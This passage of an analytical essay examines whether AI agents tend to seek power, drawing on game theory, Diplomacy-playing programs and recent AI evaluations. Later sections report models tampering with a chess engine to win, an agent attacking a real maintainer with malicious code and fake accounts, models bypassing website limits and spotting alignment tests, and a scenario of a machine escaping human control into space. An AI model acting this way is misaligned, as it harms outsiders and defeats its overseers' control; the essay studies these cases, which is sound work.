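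A commenter on the post called the result obvious, since playing better at a constant-sum game leaves others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had not believed the theorem at first, because he expected the players' POWER to add up to the constant however they played. He also noted that the theorem leaves out the power a driver gains in a game of chicken by tearing off the steering wheel. The definition of POWER holds everyone else's play fixed, so a player can never raise their POWER by discarding an option.

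When players share the same payoffs, one can gain POWER without another losing it. Suppose two colleagues each get 2 if they both adopt new software, 1 if they both keep the old, and 0 if they choose differently. Each has a POWER of 1 if both keep the old software and 2 if both switch. Stavrianos suspected, but did not prove, that with identical payoffs the players' total POWER equals the sum of their best possible payoffs. This requires good coordination. If both colleagues keep the old software, neither can gain by switching alone, yet their total is 2 instead of 4.

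### When scarcity makes the world nearly zero-sum

A defender of the analogy with games can reply that agents with unrelated goals still compete for the same land, energy and computers. In the discussion under Stavrianos's post, Turner described this as the intuition behind the work, saying that if goals conflict, then in worlds like ours one person can gain power after some point only if someone else loses it.

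Suppose two agents want the same ten machines and value each machine they hold at 1. Their payoffs add up to 10 however the machines are divided, so the contest is constant-sum. An extra way of acquiring machines therefore can't hurt the agent that gains it. This conclusion no longer follows if fighting breaks some of the machines or if the agents can build more. It may also fail if one agent mainly needs machines and the other mainly needs electricity, because both could gain by trading. If five machines are enough for each agent's goal, the agents have no conflict.

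The reply doesn't require payoffs to be exactly opposed. Suppose the payoffs in a two-player game always add up to between c and c + S. The opponent can hold the player to the guaranteed value v, and would then receive at least c − v. The opponent must do at least that well at any equilibrium, so the player gets at most v + S. With an extra option, the player still gets at least v, so the option can lower the player's payoff by at most S. If fighting over the ten machines breaks at most two of them, S is 2. In the original entry game, the total is 3 if the rival stays out and −1 in a price war, so S is 4, and the incumbent lost 2.

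So the reply holds where what the agents could create or destroy together is small compared with what they are competing for. Schelling thought this was uncommon even among enemies, because both sides in a war usually want to avoid some of the damage. He thought interests would be completely opposed only in a war of extermination.

Leonardos and Melolidakis discuss another class of games in which players gain nothing from commitment, even if their combined payoffs vary widely. In these games, no player can raise both payoffs by changing only their own strategy, and if such a change makes no difference to one player, it makes none to the other. Every equilibrium gives each player the most they can guarantee themselves, so an extra option cannot hurt if the enlarged game still belongs to the class. The entry game is outside the class because an incumbent that accommodates instead of fighting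 raises both firms' payoffs. Chicken is also outside it because swerving to avoid a crash helps both drivers.

Opposition can also come from what the agents want. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) note in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that any two-player game becomes zero-sum if both players care only about the difference between their payoffs. In the entry game, an incumbent of this kind would fight, because fighting gives it a lead of 1 and accommodating gives it a lead of 0. The rival would still enter, because it would then trail by 1 rather than 3. The option to accommodate would therefore do the incumbent no harm. But both sides would have to value relative position for its own sake, and scarcity alone does not make them do so.

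An agent might also treat a situation as zero-sum when it isn't, for example by always choosing the action with the best worst case. Hargreaves Heap and Seven found that experience or competition won't necessarily correct this, because in some general-sum games two players who both follow this rule each do better than they would at any Nash equilibrium.

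## More than two agents with partly shared aims

With three or more players, any two may be able to gain at the third's expense, and much of what a player can do depends on whether others will help. Keeping options open then has a drawback, because others may avoid a partner who could easily leave or turn on them. This drawback doesn't arise in chess, where a player never has to choose an ally.

### Coalitions and balancing

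Suppose three heirs, Ann, Ben and Cem, must divide $90, and any two can impose a division by voting for it. If every pair is equally likely to agree and splits the money evenly, each heir can expect $30. If Ann and Ben both commit to voting only with each other, they get $45 each. But if only Ann makes this commitment, she and Cem both need Ben's vote, and he can make them compete to accept less until he has nearly all the money. Ann therefore gains from giving up her freedom to change partners if Ben does the same, but loses badly if she does it alone.

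Gaining strength can also lead the other players to unite against you. Suppose three states have four, three and three armies, and the larger force wins any war. Any two can defeat the third, so the state with four is no safer than its neighbours. A fifth army would make no difference, since the neighbours would still have six between them, but with seven armies the state could defeat both at once. The neighbours therefore have a reason to attack together while they can still win. Political scientists call joining forces against a stronger state "balancing". It makes gaining visible options less useful to the strongest state, and staying free to form alliances more useful to the others.

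Balancing, in which weaker players unite against the leader, cannot happen in chess because there are only two players. With three players, a lead that would help win a chess game might unite the other two. The danger lasts until the leader can defeat the others even if they work together, which fits Tarsney's point that near-absolute power may be worth large risks even where smaller gains in power are not.

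### Specialisation and promises

Trade and teamwork usually require people to give up some independence. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) gives the example of agents that turn raw material into a product through a series of steps. Each agent can do every step alone, or the agents can form an assembly line, which is more efficient because each one specialises. But if any agent on the line fails, production stops.

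They model this choice as a two-player game. A player who relies on the other earns 3, or nothing if the other turns hostile. A player who takes precautions earns 2 either way. If the other turns hostile with probability p, relying on them earns 3(1 − p) on average, which is more than 2 when p is below 1/3. A player therefore has less reason to protect its independence when its partner is more trustworthy. This is true whatever the agents are producing, so giving up options can itself be a means to many different goals.

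Reputation also changes how much options are worth. Suppose a merchant could gain 3 by cheating a customer, but five others would hear about it and each take away business worth 1. She would lose 2 overall by cheating, though she would come out ahead if nobody else found out. The option to break a promise is worth less when more potential partners would learn of it. A good reputation also attracts partners the merchant wouldn't otherwise have.

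Promises help only if something discourages agents from breaking them. According to DeepMind's *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, artificial agents cooperate better when they can negotiate, but agents that break their agreements beat those that always keep them. Agents that punish broken agreements make others less likely to break theirs.

Whether language models keep their word depends heavily on the game. In *When Agents Lie*, three models played six repeated games in groups, for ten rounds each. The models formed a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were lies when the model made them, because its private plan was already different.

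### Why self-play loses its guarantee

Many game programs learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. In a two-player zero-sum game, self-play that reaches a Nash equilibrium produces a safe strategy, one that secures the player's guaranteed value against any opponent. If an opponent could push the player below that value, the opponent would gain whatever the player lost. The copy could have gained in the same way during training, so training would not have reached an equilibrium.

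*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) explains why this reasoning fails in other games. Even two players with identical aims can fail to coordinate. Suppose each player chooses one of two actions, and both get 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. One program, playing against copies of itself, may settle on the first action, while another settles on the second. Both habits are equilibria, but the two programs get 0 when they play each other.

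With three players, a strategy can also be unsafe because the other two may attack its user together. In MacQueen and Wright's example, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. An attack takes 1 from a victim who is relaxing or busy attacking someone else. Suppose players 1 and 2 attack each other, which achieves nothing, and player 0 relaxes. If player 1 alone switched to attacking player 0, it would win 1 from player 0 and lose 1 to player 2. Nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, so self-play can settle on these strategies. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, each gains 1 and player 0 loses 2. Player 0 could have prevented this by defending, without giving anything up, but had no reason to learn to do so because nobody attacked it in training.

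MacQueen and Wright also identify multiplayer games in which self-play remains fairly safe. These games are close to a collection of separate two-player constant-sum games, one for each pair of players. Let δ be the most by which a player's real payoff differs from its total in the pairwise games, and let γ be the most a player at equilibrium could gain by changing strategy in one of them. With n players, new opponents can make a self-taught player worse off than in training by at most

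(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

In the example with attacks, δ is 0 and γ is 1, so the limit is 2, exactly what player 0 loses.

MacQueen and Wright tested this on a three-player version of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards. Around the strategies that their learning algorithm found, γ averaged 0.004 and δ averaged 0.009, which limits the loss to about 0.026. The limit averaged 2.5 times the largest loss they found when strategies from separate training runs played each other. Both numbers were much higher for a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game that relies on conventions. They conjecture that self-taught programs do well at multiplayer Texas hold 'em because good players there also stay in a part of the game that nearly splits into pairwise contests, but the full game is too large to check directly.

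Researchers had already seen self-play fail in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about alliances. The program DORA, which learned the version without messages through self-play, did well against copies of itself but badly against players who behaved like humans. Its successors also drew on human play, and the most recent tournaments use language models that nobody trained specifically for the game. MacQueen and Wright's result does not cover those models, so there is no assurance that any tendency they have to keep or give up options in Diplomacy is safe.

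### A slow human and a fast AI

In 2022, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo used small simulated worlds to study whether agents with unrelated goals would compete for power. Xu's comment about mobility in chess had inspired the work. In the simplest world, two agents move around a three-by-three grid and can share a cell. One represents a human and the other an AI that learns much faster. Each of the 81 combinations of positions gives each agent a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1.

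To represent the difference in speed, they had the human learn first. For each set of rewards, the human found its best policy while the AI moved at random. They then froze that policy and let the AI find its own best policy against it. To calculate the human's POWER, they used Turner and colleagues' formula but replaced the value of the best policy with the value of the frozen policy against the trained AI, averaged over both agents' possible rewards. The frozen policy is usually no longer optimal once the AI has learned. They calculated the AI's POWER using the AI's own rewards and its best policy against the human's frozen policy.

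When the two agents always had the same rewards, they had the same POWER in every state. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal.

When the agents' rewards were unrelated, states that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less (a correlation of about −0.5), even though neither was rewarded for harming the other. Harris and Suo also gave the agents identical rewards in some cases and unrelated rewards in the rest. The correlation did not rise to zero until the rewards were identical in about 20% of cases.

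This result depends heavily on how the rewards were assigned. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so agents with unrelated goals compete to control the same outcome. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, with values drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. If the human chooses the outcome, the human can expect a value of 4/5. The human can also expect 4/5 if an AI with the same values chooses, but only 1/2 if the AI's values are unrelated. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, the AI's position would have made no difference to the human, since agents on this grid can pass through each other.

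The human also cannot respond to the AI. Its policy comes from a world where the AI moved at random, and the human never learns, bargains or finds an ally afterwards. The AI can exploit this policy almost perfectly, which seems to be why the AI's POWER hardly depended on where the human was. An experiment where both agents kept learning could give a different result.

In a larger maze with 31 cells, unrelated goals again put the agents' POWER at odds. Harris and Suo then stopped the agents from sharing a cell. The effect depended on how far ahead the agents looked. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they stood next to each other, so they had a common interest in keeping apart, which weakened their conflict. The conflict between far-sighted agents became worse, because the AI had the most POWER where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The advantage of blocking the corridor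 appeared quite suddenly as Harris and Suo lengthened the agents' planning horizon. Harris describes the findings as based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent can also take away one person's options while trying to expand another's. One proposal is that an AI assistant that doesn't know what a person wants should increase that person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions determine which states they reach. Someone locked in a room without the key has less empowerment than someone locked in with it. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested what such an assistant does when another person is present, in *When Empowerment Disempowers*.

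The grid worlds contain a user, a bystander and an assistant that tries to increase only the user's empowerment. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal. In some grids, they must touch a key first. They can stand on the goal square together, so one's success doesn't prevent the other's. In one grid, the assistant pushes a box that blocks the bystander's way out of a hallway, although it could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without moving the box. In another, the assistant learns to freeze the bystander for four time steps.

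Yang and colleagues also trained assistants on three simpler objectives, including the number of different states the user can reach, which is much like mobility measured over several moves. With each of the four objectives, the assistant disempowered the bystander in all four example grids.

They then moved the keys and goals to make 110 versions of the grid with the hallway. In 106 of them, the assistant that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant could not block it with the box. When they had the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment instead, it increased the bystander's in 52% of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. But the user earned less reward.

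All 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the result of 106 out of 110 doesn't show how often such harm occurs in general. Yang and colleagues designed the grids by hand and note that the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that fits only one person at a time. Where there is one, though, an assistant that doesn't seek power for itself can still reduce another person's options, even if its user's goal doesn't conflict with that person's.

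### Diplomacy between chess and the world

In Diplomacy, seven powers fight over Europe. Players negotiate, then write their orders in secret and reveal them together. As Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) explains, each unit has a strength of 1, each supporting unit adds 1, and the stronger side wins, with no luck involved. A lone army therefore can't dislodge another, but it can with the support of a second army, which may belong to a different power. Counting a player's legal orders would miss much of what the player can do, because the best orders often work only if someone else helps.

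Meta's program Diplodocus plays a version of Diplomacy in which players cannot send messages. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, Meta's program for the full game. When Diplodocus played Germany, it built fleets instead of the usual armies, which left its western border weak. The plan would fail if France attacked, but most people playing France didn't attack, because they saw no threat in a German fleet. Zijlstra says experienced players learn to wait, find out who is friendly and then choose an ally, which gives more consistent results. He suspects they would score better on average if they committed early, as Diplodocus does.

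In this game, a very strong program gave up options that human experts prefer to keep. Playing England, it once abandoned its whole homeland, and with it the ability to build new units, then won the territory back and finished in an extremely strong position. These are one player's recollections, without statistics, but they count against the idea that stronger play always means keeping more options. The German fleet is also consistent with balancing, since France left alone a neighbour that didn't look dangerous.

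Diplodocus could also look more committed than it was. Playing Italy against Zijlstra's Austria, it gave his units support that had no tactical use, which he took as an offer to cooperate. Once he left his position slightly exposed, it launched a crippling attack.

Cicero mostly told the truth about its plans, because each lie makes other players less likely to trust the liar. When it planned to attack someone, it often stopped writing to them, because a filter blocked honest messages that would have harmed its plan. In the next round it would apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time. According to Zijlstra, this worked surprisingly well unless Cicero tried it repeatedly on the same player.

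It is less clear how much Cicero's diplomacy helped it win. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that, in one experiment, limiting or stopping Cicero's messages did not significantly change its high score. It also reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 games in the same research, although human players were more deceptive and more persuasive. Cicero's success therefore seems to owe more to its tactics than to gaining other players' trust.

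More recent tournaments use general-purpose language models. Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* describes games in which seven models command the great powers, lie to one another and form shaky alliances. According to Every, the models that did best learned to deceive and betray the other players. Every's *Would your LLM ever lie to you* reports that OpenAI's o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before attacking. DeepSeek's R1 was more open about its ambitions and began one game with "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." An open threat gives the other players a reason to unite against whoever made it, which a false alliance avoids by hiding the danger. But the models also differed in tactical skill, so we cannot tell from their results how much concealment helped. A fairer test would have the same model play many games with and without threats.

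Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, ran a more controlled comparison. The model being tested always played France, against six copies of a smaller model, in 20 games per condition. With negotiation, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Moonshot's Kimi-K2, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.79). Without negotiation, its lead was 3.1 points (p = 0.021). *Democratizing Diplomacy* links o3's stronger play without messages to its not being bound by negotiated obligations. If this is right, promises restricted what o3 could do. But the fact that only one of the leads is statistically significant does not show that the two leads differ. The researchers also measured how friendly the other powers were towards each model, but they compared models at equal military size, which removes from the comparison most of any tendency to turn against the strongest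 power.

Other games require deception. *So Long Sucker* reports 162 games between four language models. John Nash and three colleagues designed the game in 1950, and a player can win only by eventually betraying their allies. A commenter objected that the results were too one-sided to be much of a contest. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, found that models can now carry out elaborate secret schemes as a team in Blood on the Clocktower, a game of hidden roles. But the rules assign the teams, so this result does not show that models can choose whom to trust.

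Diplomacy is more like the world than chess is, because players choose their allies and can write whatever they like to one another. But only four kinds of order affect the board: hold, move, support and convoy. Every player wants to dominate the same map, no new power can enter, and nobody can create more territory. Allies can therefore both gain territory only by leaving less for the other players, whereas agents working on an assembly line can all end up with more.

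## Closed rules and the counting of options

Board games have closed rules. Players know every kind of legal move before they start, and any two people who count the moves in a position will get the same number. The argument about AI depends on having a complete list of options and an agreed way to count them, because it compares situations by how many options they offer. Outside games, nobody has a complete list of what an agent could do, and people can reasonably disagree about how to count the options they know about.

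In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described a small world, in which a person can list every available act, every relevant state of affairs and the consequence of each combination. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and isn't sure about a sixth. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so there are six possible consequences. In a real kitchen, the cook could also borrow an egg from a neighbour or make something else for dinner. Later writers call this kind of situation a large world. Whoever draws up a small world has left out some acts and decided that certain differences don't matter.

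Chess is a small world in this sense, although Savage thought that people could not plan even one game completely. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) treats the chess that engines play as a reduced, abstracted world, distinct from the sport. A tournament player can also offer a draw, resign or try to unsettle the opponent, and a count of legal moves includes none of these options.

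### What counts as one option

Even in chess, the number of moves depends on a convention. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes a queen, rook, bishop or knight, and programs count these as four moves, though players nearly always choose the queen. A player with such a pawn and 30 other moves has a mobility of 34, or 31 if promotion counts as a single move. The convention does little harm, because everyone uses the same one and few positions have a pawn about to promote.

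Suppose an AI agent can either delete a file or email its owner about it. If emailing counts as one option, the agent has two options. If each possible wording counts separately, it might have a thousand emails and one deletion to choose from. If every outcome has an independent random value, as assumed earlier, the agent sends an email half the time under the first count and 99.9% of the time under the second. The agent and its computer are the same in both cases, so at most one prediction can be right.

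### Dreamland

Thorstad uses this problem to challenge a theorem by Turner and colleagues. Under the theorem, one situation has at least as much POWER as another, for most goals, if it contains a relabelled copy of the other's options. In their example, an agent can enter either of two rooms or shut down for good. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave the network. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

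If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that Dreamland is favoured over both rooms for most goals, whatever the agent's discount rate. Dreamland doesn't have to be very large. For a very patient agent with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 in the better room. It is 3/4 in a Dreamland with three states, if the agent can stay in any of them, and 0.99 in one with 99 such states.

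The same thing happens to the simpler calculation, in which 99% of agents with random goals avoided shutdown because shutdown was one outcome and staying on led to 99 others. If we replace shutdown with 9,801 ways of counting sheep in Dreamland and leave the other 99 outcomes unchanged, 99% of the agents choose to count sheep.

Thorstad puts a dilemma to anyone who relies on the theorem. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and teaching their agents about it. Or they can answer that a sophisticated agent would see how alike the states of Dreamland are and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but it gives up the kind of counting that led to the conclusion about shutdown. If thousands of sheep-counting states appeal to an agent about as much as a single shutdown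 state does, the number of states is little help in predicting what the agent will choose.

The theorem still holds, because it takes a list of states as given and proves something about that list. Dreamland is a problem for people who apply the theorem to real machines, since they have to write the list themselves. A defender could try to repair the argument by merging outcomes that agents value equally, or by relying on inclusion instead of counting.

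### Merging outcomes that agents value alike

If every state in Dreamland has the same value for a given agent, all 9,801 count as one option, and the share of agents that choose Dreamland falls from 99% to 1%. This seems right for an agent that wants to build bridges, since no state in Dreamland has any. The original worry about shutdown then returns.

But the same merging applies outside Dreamland. Suppose an agent cares only about whether a parcel arrives by noon. The 99 outcomes it could bring about by staying on then fall into two groups, depending on whether the parcel arrives by then. If shutdown counts as a third possibility with its own random value, two thirds of such agents avoid it, down from 99%. And if the agent has already posted the parcel, shutting down has the same result as leaving the parcel alone, so only agents that want to stop it have a reason to stay on.

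Merging therefore requires us to know which differences the agents care about, but instrumental convergence was supposed to predict their behaviour without that knowledge. The repaired argument works for agents that care about many features of the world far into the future, but it is much weaker for agents with narrow, short-term goals.

How an agent counts outcomes also affects how much power over people is worth to it. Thorstad cites an argument by Gallow that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. An agent that cares about trade or conversation would probably count fewer distinct outcomes in a world where people had lost their influence, while one that cares only about how much steel exists might count more.

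### Relying on inclusion

Comparing situations by inclusion requires no counting. If one situation offers every outcome that another does, merging similar outcomes doesn't change that, because the same outcomes are merged in both. Inclusion doesn't hold in either direction between Dreamland and either room, so it gives no reason to expect agents to go to Dreamland. Tarsney's result about randomly chosen agents needs only inclusion between sets of lotteries.

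We can't use inclusion to compare shutting down with staying on either, at least in Turner and colleagues' example. An agent in one of the rooms can never reach the shutdown state, so the room's options don't include it. If the agent had its own off switch, it could stay on today and shut down tomorrow. Staying on would then include shutting down, but only if being off from tomorrow counts as the same outcome as being off from today. Merging outcomes never removes an inclusion, but splitting them can, and if we describe outcomes as finely as Gallow does, no act includes another. Anyone who relies on inclusion must therefore also decide which differences between outcomes to ignore, although this takes fewer decisions than a full count.

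Inclusion works best for things that an agent can give up without losing anything else. Someone with $200 can do almost anything that someone with $100 can, if necessary by giving half of it away first. Spare computing time is similar. Control over people is different, because an agent that has taken over an institution can't simply restore the trust and cooperation it had before. So inclusion supports the claim that agents will tend to accept free resources, provided nobody reacts badly to their having them, but it gives much weaker support to claims about shutdown or control.

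### Options missing from the list

An incomplete list causes a different error, because it may leave out the best option. In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) criticizes models of conflict between people and advanced AI for this reason. These models define power relative to a fixed environment, usually Earth, so seeking power looks like taking control of Earth. In one such model, by Saklakov, a machine either accepts a risk of shutdown at every step or accepts a one-time loss to remove the risk by confronting people. Potapov adds a third option, in which the machine cooperates with people while gradually building an industrial base in space, beyond their reach.

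Potapov's argument is qualitative, but a toy example shows how it could work. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step, faces a 1% risk of shutdown at each step and values each later step 1% less than the one before. Accepting the risk forever is worth about 50. Confronting people would end the risk but use up 30 units of reward, which makes it worth 70, so with only these two options the machine would confront them. If it could instead cooperate for 20 steps and be safe from then on, that would be worth about 84, minus the reward used up in building the base. The machine would cooperate as long as building the base used up less than about 13.

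The machine still ends up beyond human control in this example, so the extra option changes how it seeks power but doesn't remove the motive. Potapov accepts that incentives to seek power and resist shutdown would remain. A situation can also look safer than it is if the missing options are ones that people would dislike.

### Engines that never leave the board

Chess engines passed the best human players decades ago, and none has ever tried to acquire money, hardware or influence. An engine can only output legal chess moves, so it has no way to acquire these things. That is the reply to sceptics who see the engines' record as evidence against instrumental convergence. They argue that more computing power would help an engine win, so a very capable player that pursues whatever helps it should have sought some.

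The reply is correct, and it means the engines' record provides very little evidence for either side. Suppose one person believes that capable agents nearly always seek outside resources when they can, and another believes that they almost never do. Both would predict that a program limited to chess moves won't seek them, so seeing that prediction come true gives neither person a reason to change their mind.

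The record does count against the cruder idea that enough skill at any task will by itself produce an interest in the wider world. Stockfish plays far better than any person, but its search considers only positions on a chessboard. It can't compare the present with a future in which it has twice as much memory. So a system can be superhuman at a task without representing any of the resources that would help it do the task better.

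A more informative test would give an engine one extra move, a button that doubles its thinking time for the rest of the game. If programmers then trained it on wins and losses, it would probably learn to press the button, because it would win more often when it did. Few people would find this alarming, but it would confirm that ordinary engines leave outside resources alone because none of their available moves can obtain them.

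A closed list therefore does improve safety, at least while nobody extends it. But developers are reluctant to use one for general-purpose agents, because customers pay for agents that can do things nobody listed in advance.

### The same game with a wider list

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, told language models to win against a strong chess engine. The models worked through a computer's command line, so they could affect the program running the game as well as move the pieces. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by interfering with the game in 45 of 122 attempts and succeeded in seven. DeepSeek's R1 also tried this without any hint. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

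An ordinary chess engine can only make legal moves, so telling it to "win" is the same as telling it to "win by legal moves." The two instructions differ once the player can alter the game itself, and the researchers had given only the first. The wording may therefore be partly to blame. But people use such shorthand all the time, and nobody who asks a friend to beat a chess program expects the friend to tamper with it.

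The study doesn't isolate the effect of the wider list of options, since language models differ from engines in many other ways. Their training data includes text about computers, and their developers train them to get past obstacles. But the study does show that giving a system the task of playing chess doesn't restrict it to moves on the board.

### The July 2026 test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, it asked several models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action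 against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Most of these cases involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic says went beyond the task in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into an outside software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

AISI couldn't tell at first how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated by replaying the situation without internet access. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it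 still did so in 3 of 25.

They then built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model had a clearly specified target and a record of failed attempts to reach it. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task, and the main reason models gave in their reasoning for stopping short. The GPT models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's.

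| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

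Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 got the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to attack, which makes its position similar to a chess engine's. Its record gives little idea of what it would do if an attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged an attack harmful or outside its task, so its record is better evidence of restraint.

This evidence is not conclusive, however. Anthropic's newer models said far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's results are also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated. The rate for Opus 4.8 may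 be too low, because most of its runs reached the limit on how much text the model could handle.

Models justified some of their actions by reasoning as if an open-ended situation had closed rules. When asked whether the maintainer was real, they sometimes argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it. Järviniemi and colleagues found this argument in about a third of responses and classed it as invalid because it assumes that the attack was an intended route. The same reasoning works well for a chess problem, where the composer guarantees that a solution exists and that every piece on the board is there for the solver to use.

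### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases in which Claude acted on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which brings Claude's possible actions closer to a closed list.

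Anthropic's report describes examples, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. An earlier search gives some indication for severe cases. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. The review found the four serious incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. In all four, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. This rate is not comparable with the nine in 43 from the July test, because in many of the transcripts the model presumably had no reason to go beyond its instructions.

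### More options or a shorter route

All these agents took actions that nobody had listed for them, but that doesn't mean they were keeping their options open. A model that interferes with a chess game to win it is pursuing a single outcome as directly as it can.

The July attack is harder to classify because an account on a public website can serve many purposes. But Mythos 5 had an assigned target, and the attack was a possible way to reach it. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model's motive was probably to complete the task, although they say this is difficult to analyse. In their 100 scenarios, every model also began with a record of failed attempts, so the scenarios show what models do when the permitted routes seem closed, not whether they would gather access in advance because it is generally useful. Getting around the limits of a web-fetching tool is somewhat closer to gathering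 access in this way, since a less limited tool helps with almost any research task, but Claude could have done it only to read the page it needed.

One sign of option preservation would be an agent acquiring the same kind of access in many unrelated tasks, before it knew whether it would need it, and keeping it after finishing. The evidence would be stronger if this slowed down the task at hand, because the behavior couldn't then be explained as a shortcut.

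The cases do bear on Goal Pursuit, the claim that agents will pursue what is useful to them, because Mythos 5, unlike a chess engine, faced a choice like the one in Thorstad's bank robbery example. When researchers questioned it separately, about four of the added statements were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task.

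To show that language models understand moral limits on their goals, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues' findings weaken this argument. Six of the seven models they tested often continued an attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, since the researchers found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, a good answer to a direct question is weak evidence about what a model will do in the middle of a long, difficult task.

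## Games end and can be replayed

When a chess game ends, any moves the winner still had are worth nothing. They don't carry over to the next game, which starts from the usual position. An agent outside a game may have no fixed end to plan for, which can give it more reason than a chess player has to keep its options open. It may also have no chance to start again, which affects how careful it should be and how it could learn what its options are worth.

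### Options near the end of the game

Suppose an agent can either settle in one place or take a detour to a junction that leads to three places. Each place gives a fixed reward at every step, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent learns these rewards only after choosing its route. A single place gives 0.5 per step on average, and the best of three gives 0.75. If the detour carries a penalty of 1, it is worth taking only when more than four steps remain. With ten steps left, the agent gains 1.5 on average by taking it, and with two steps left it loses 0.5.

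Discounting has much the same effect as an end that could come at any time. If each step's reward counts γ times as much as the previous step's, the detour gains 0.25/(1 − γ) in total, which is more than it loses only if γ is above 0.75. An agent that doesn't discount, but faces a 25% chance after each step that the task will end, is at exactly this threshold, because the task lasts four steps on average.

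In this example the extra options bring a small reward at every step, so they lose value steadily as the end approaches. Othello is scored only at the end, and the value of mobility changes differently. Brockington's *Keyano Unplugged* describes an Othello program, Keyano, that has separate weights for each stage of the game. The weight on mobility rises rapidly as the game goes on. Once only nine squares are empty, the program switches to a solver that searches to the end of the game, and it no longer uses mobility.

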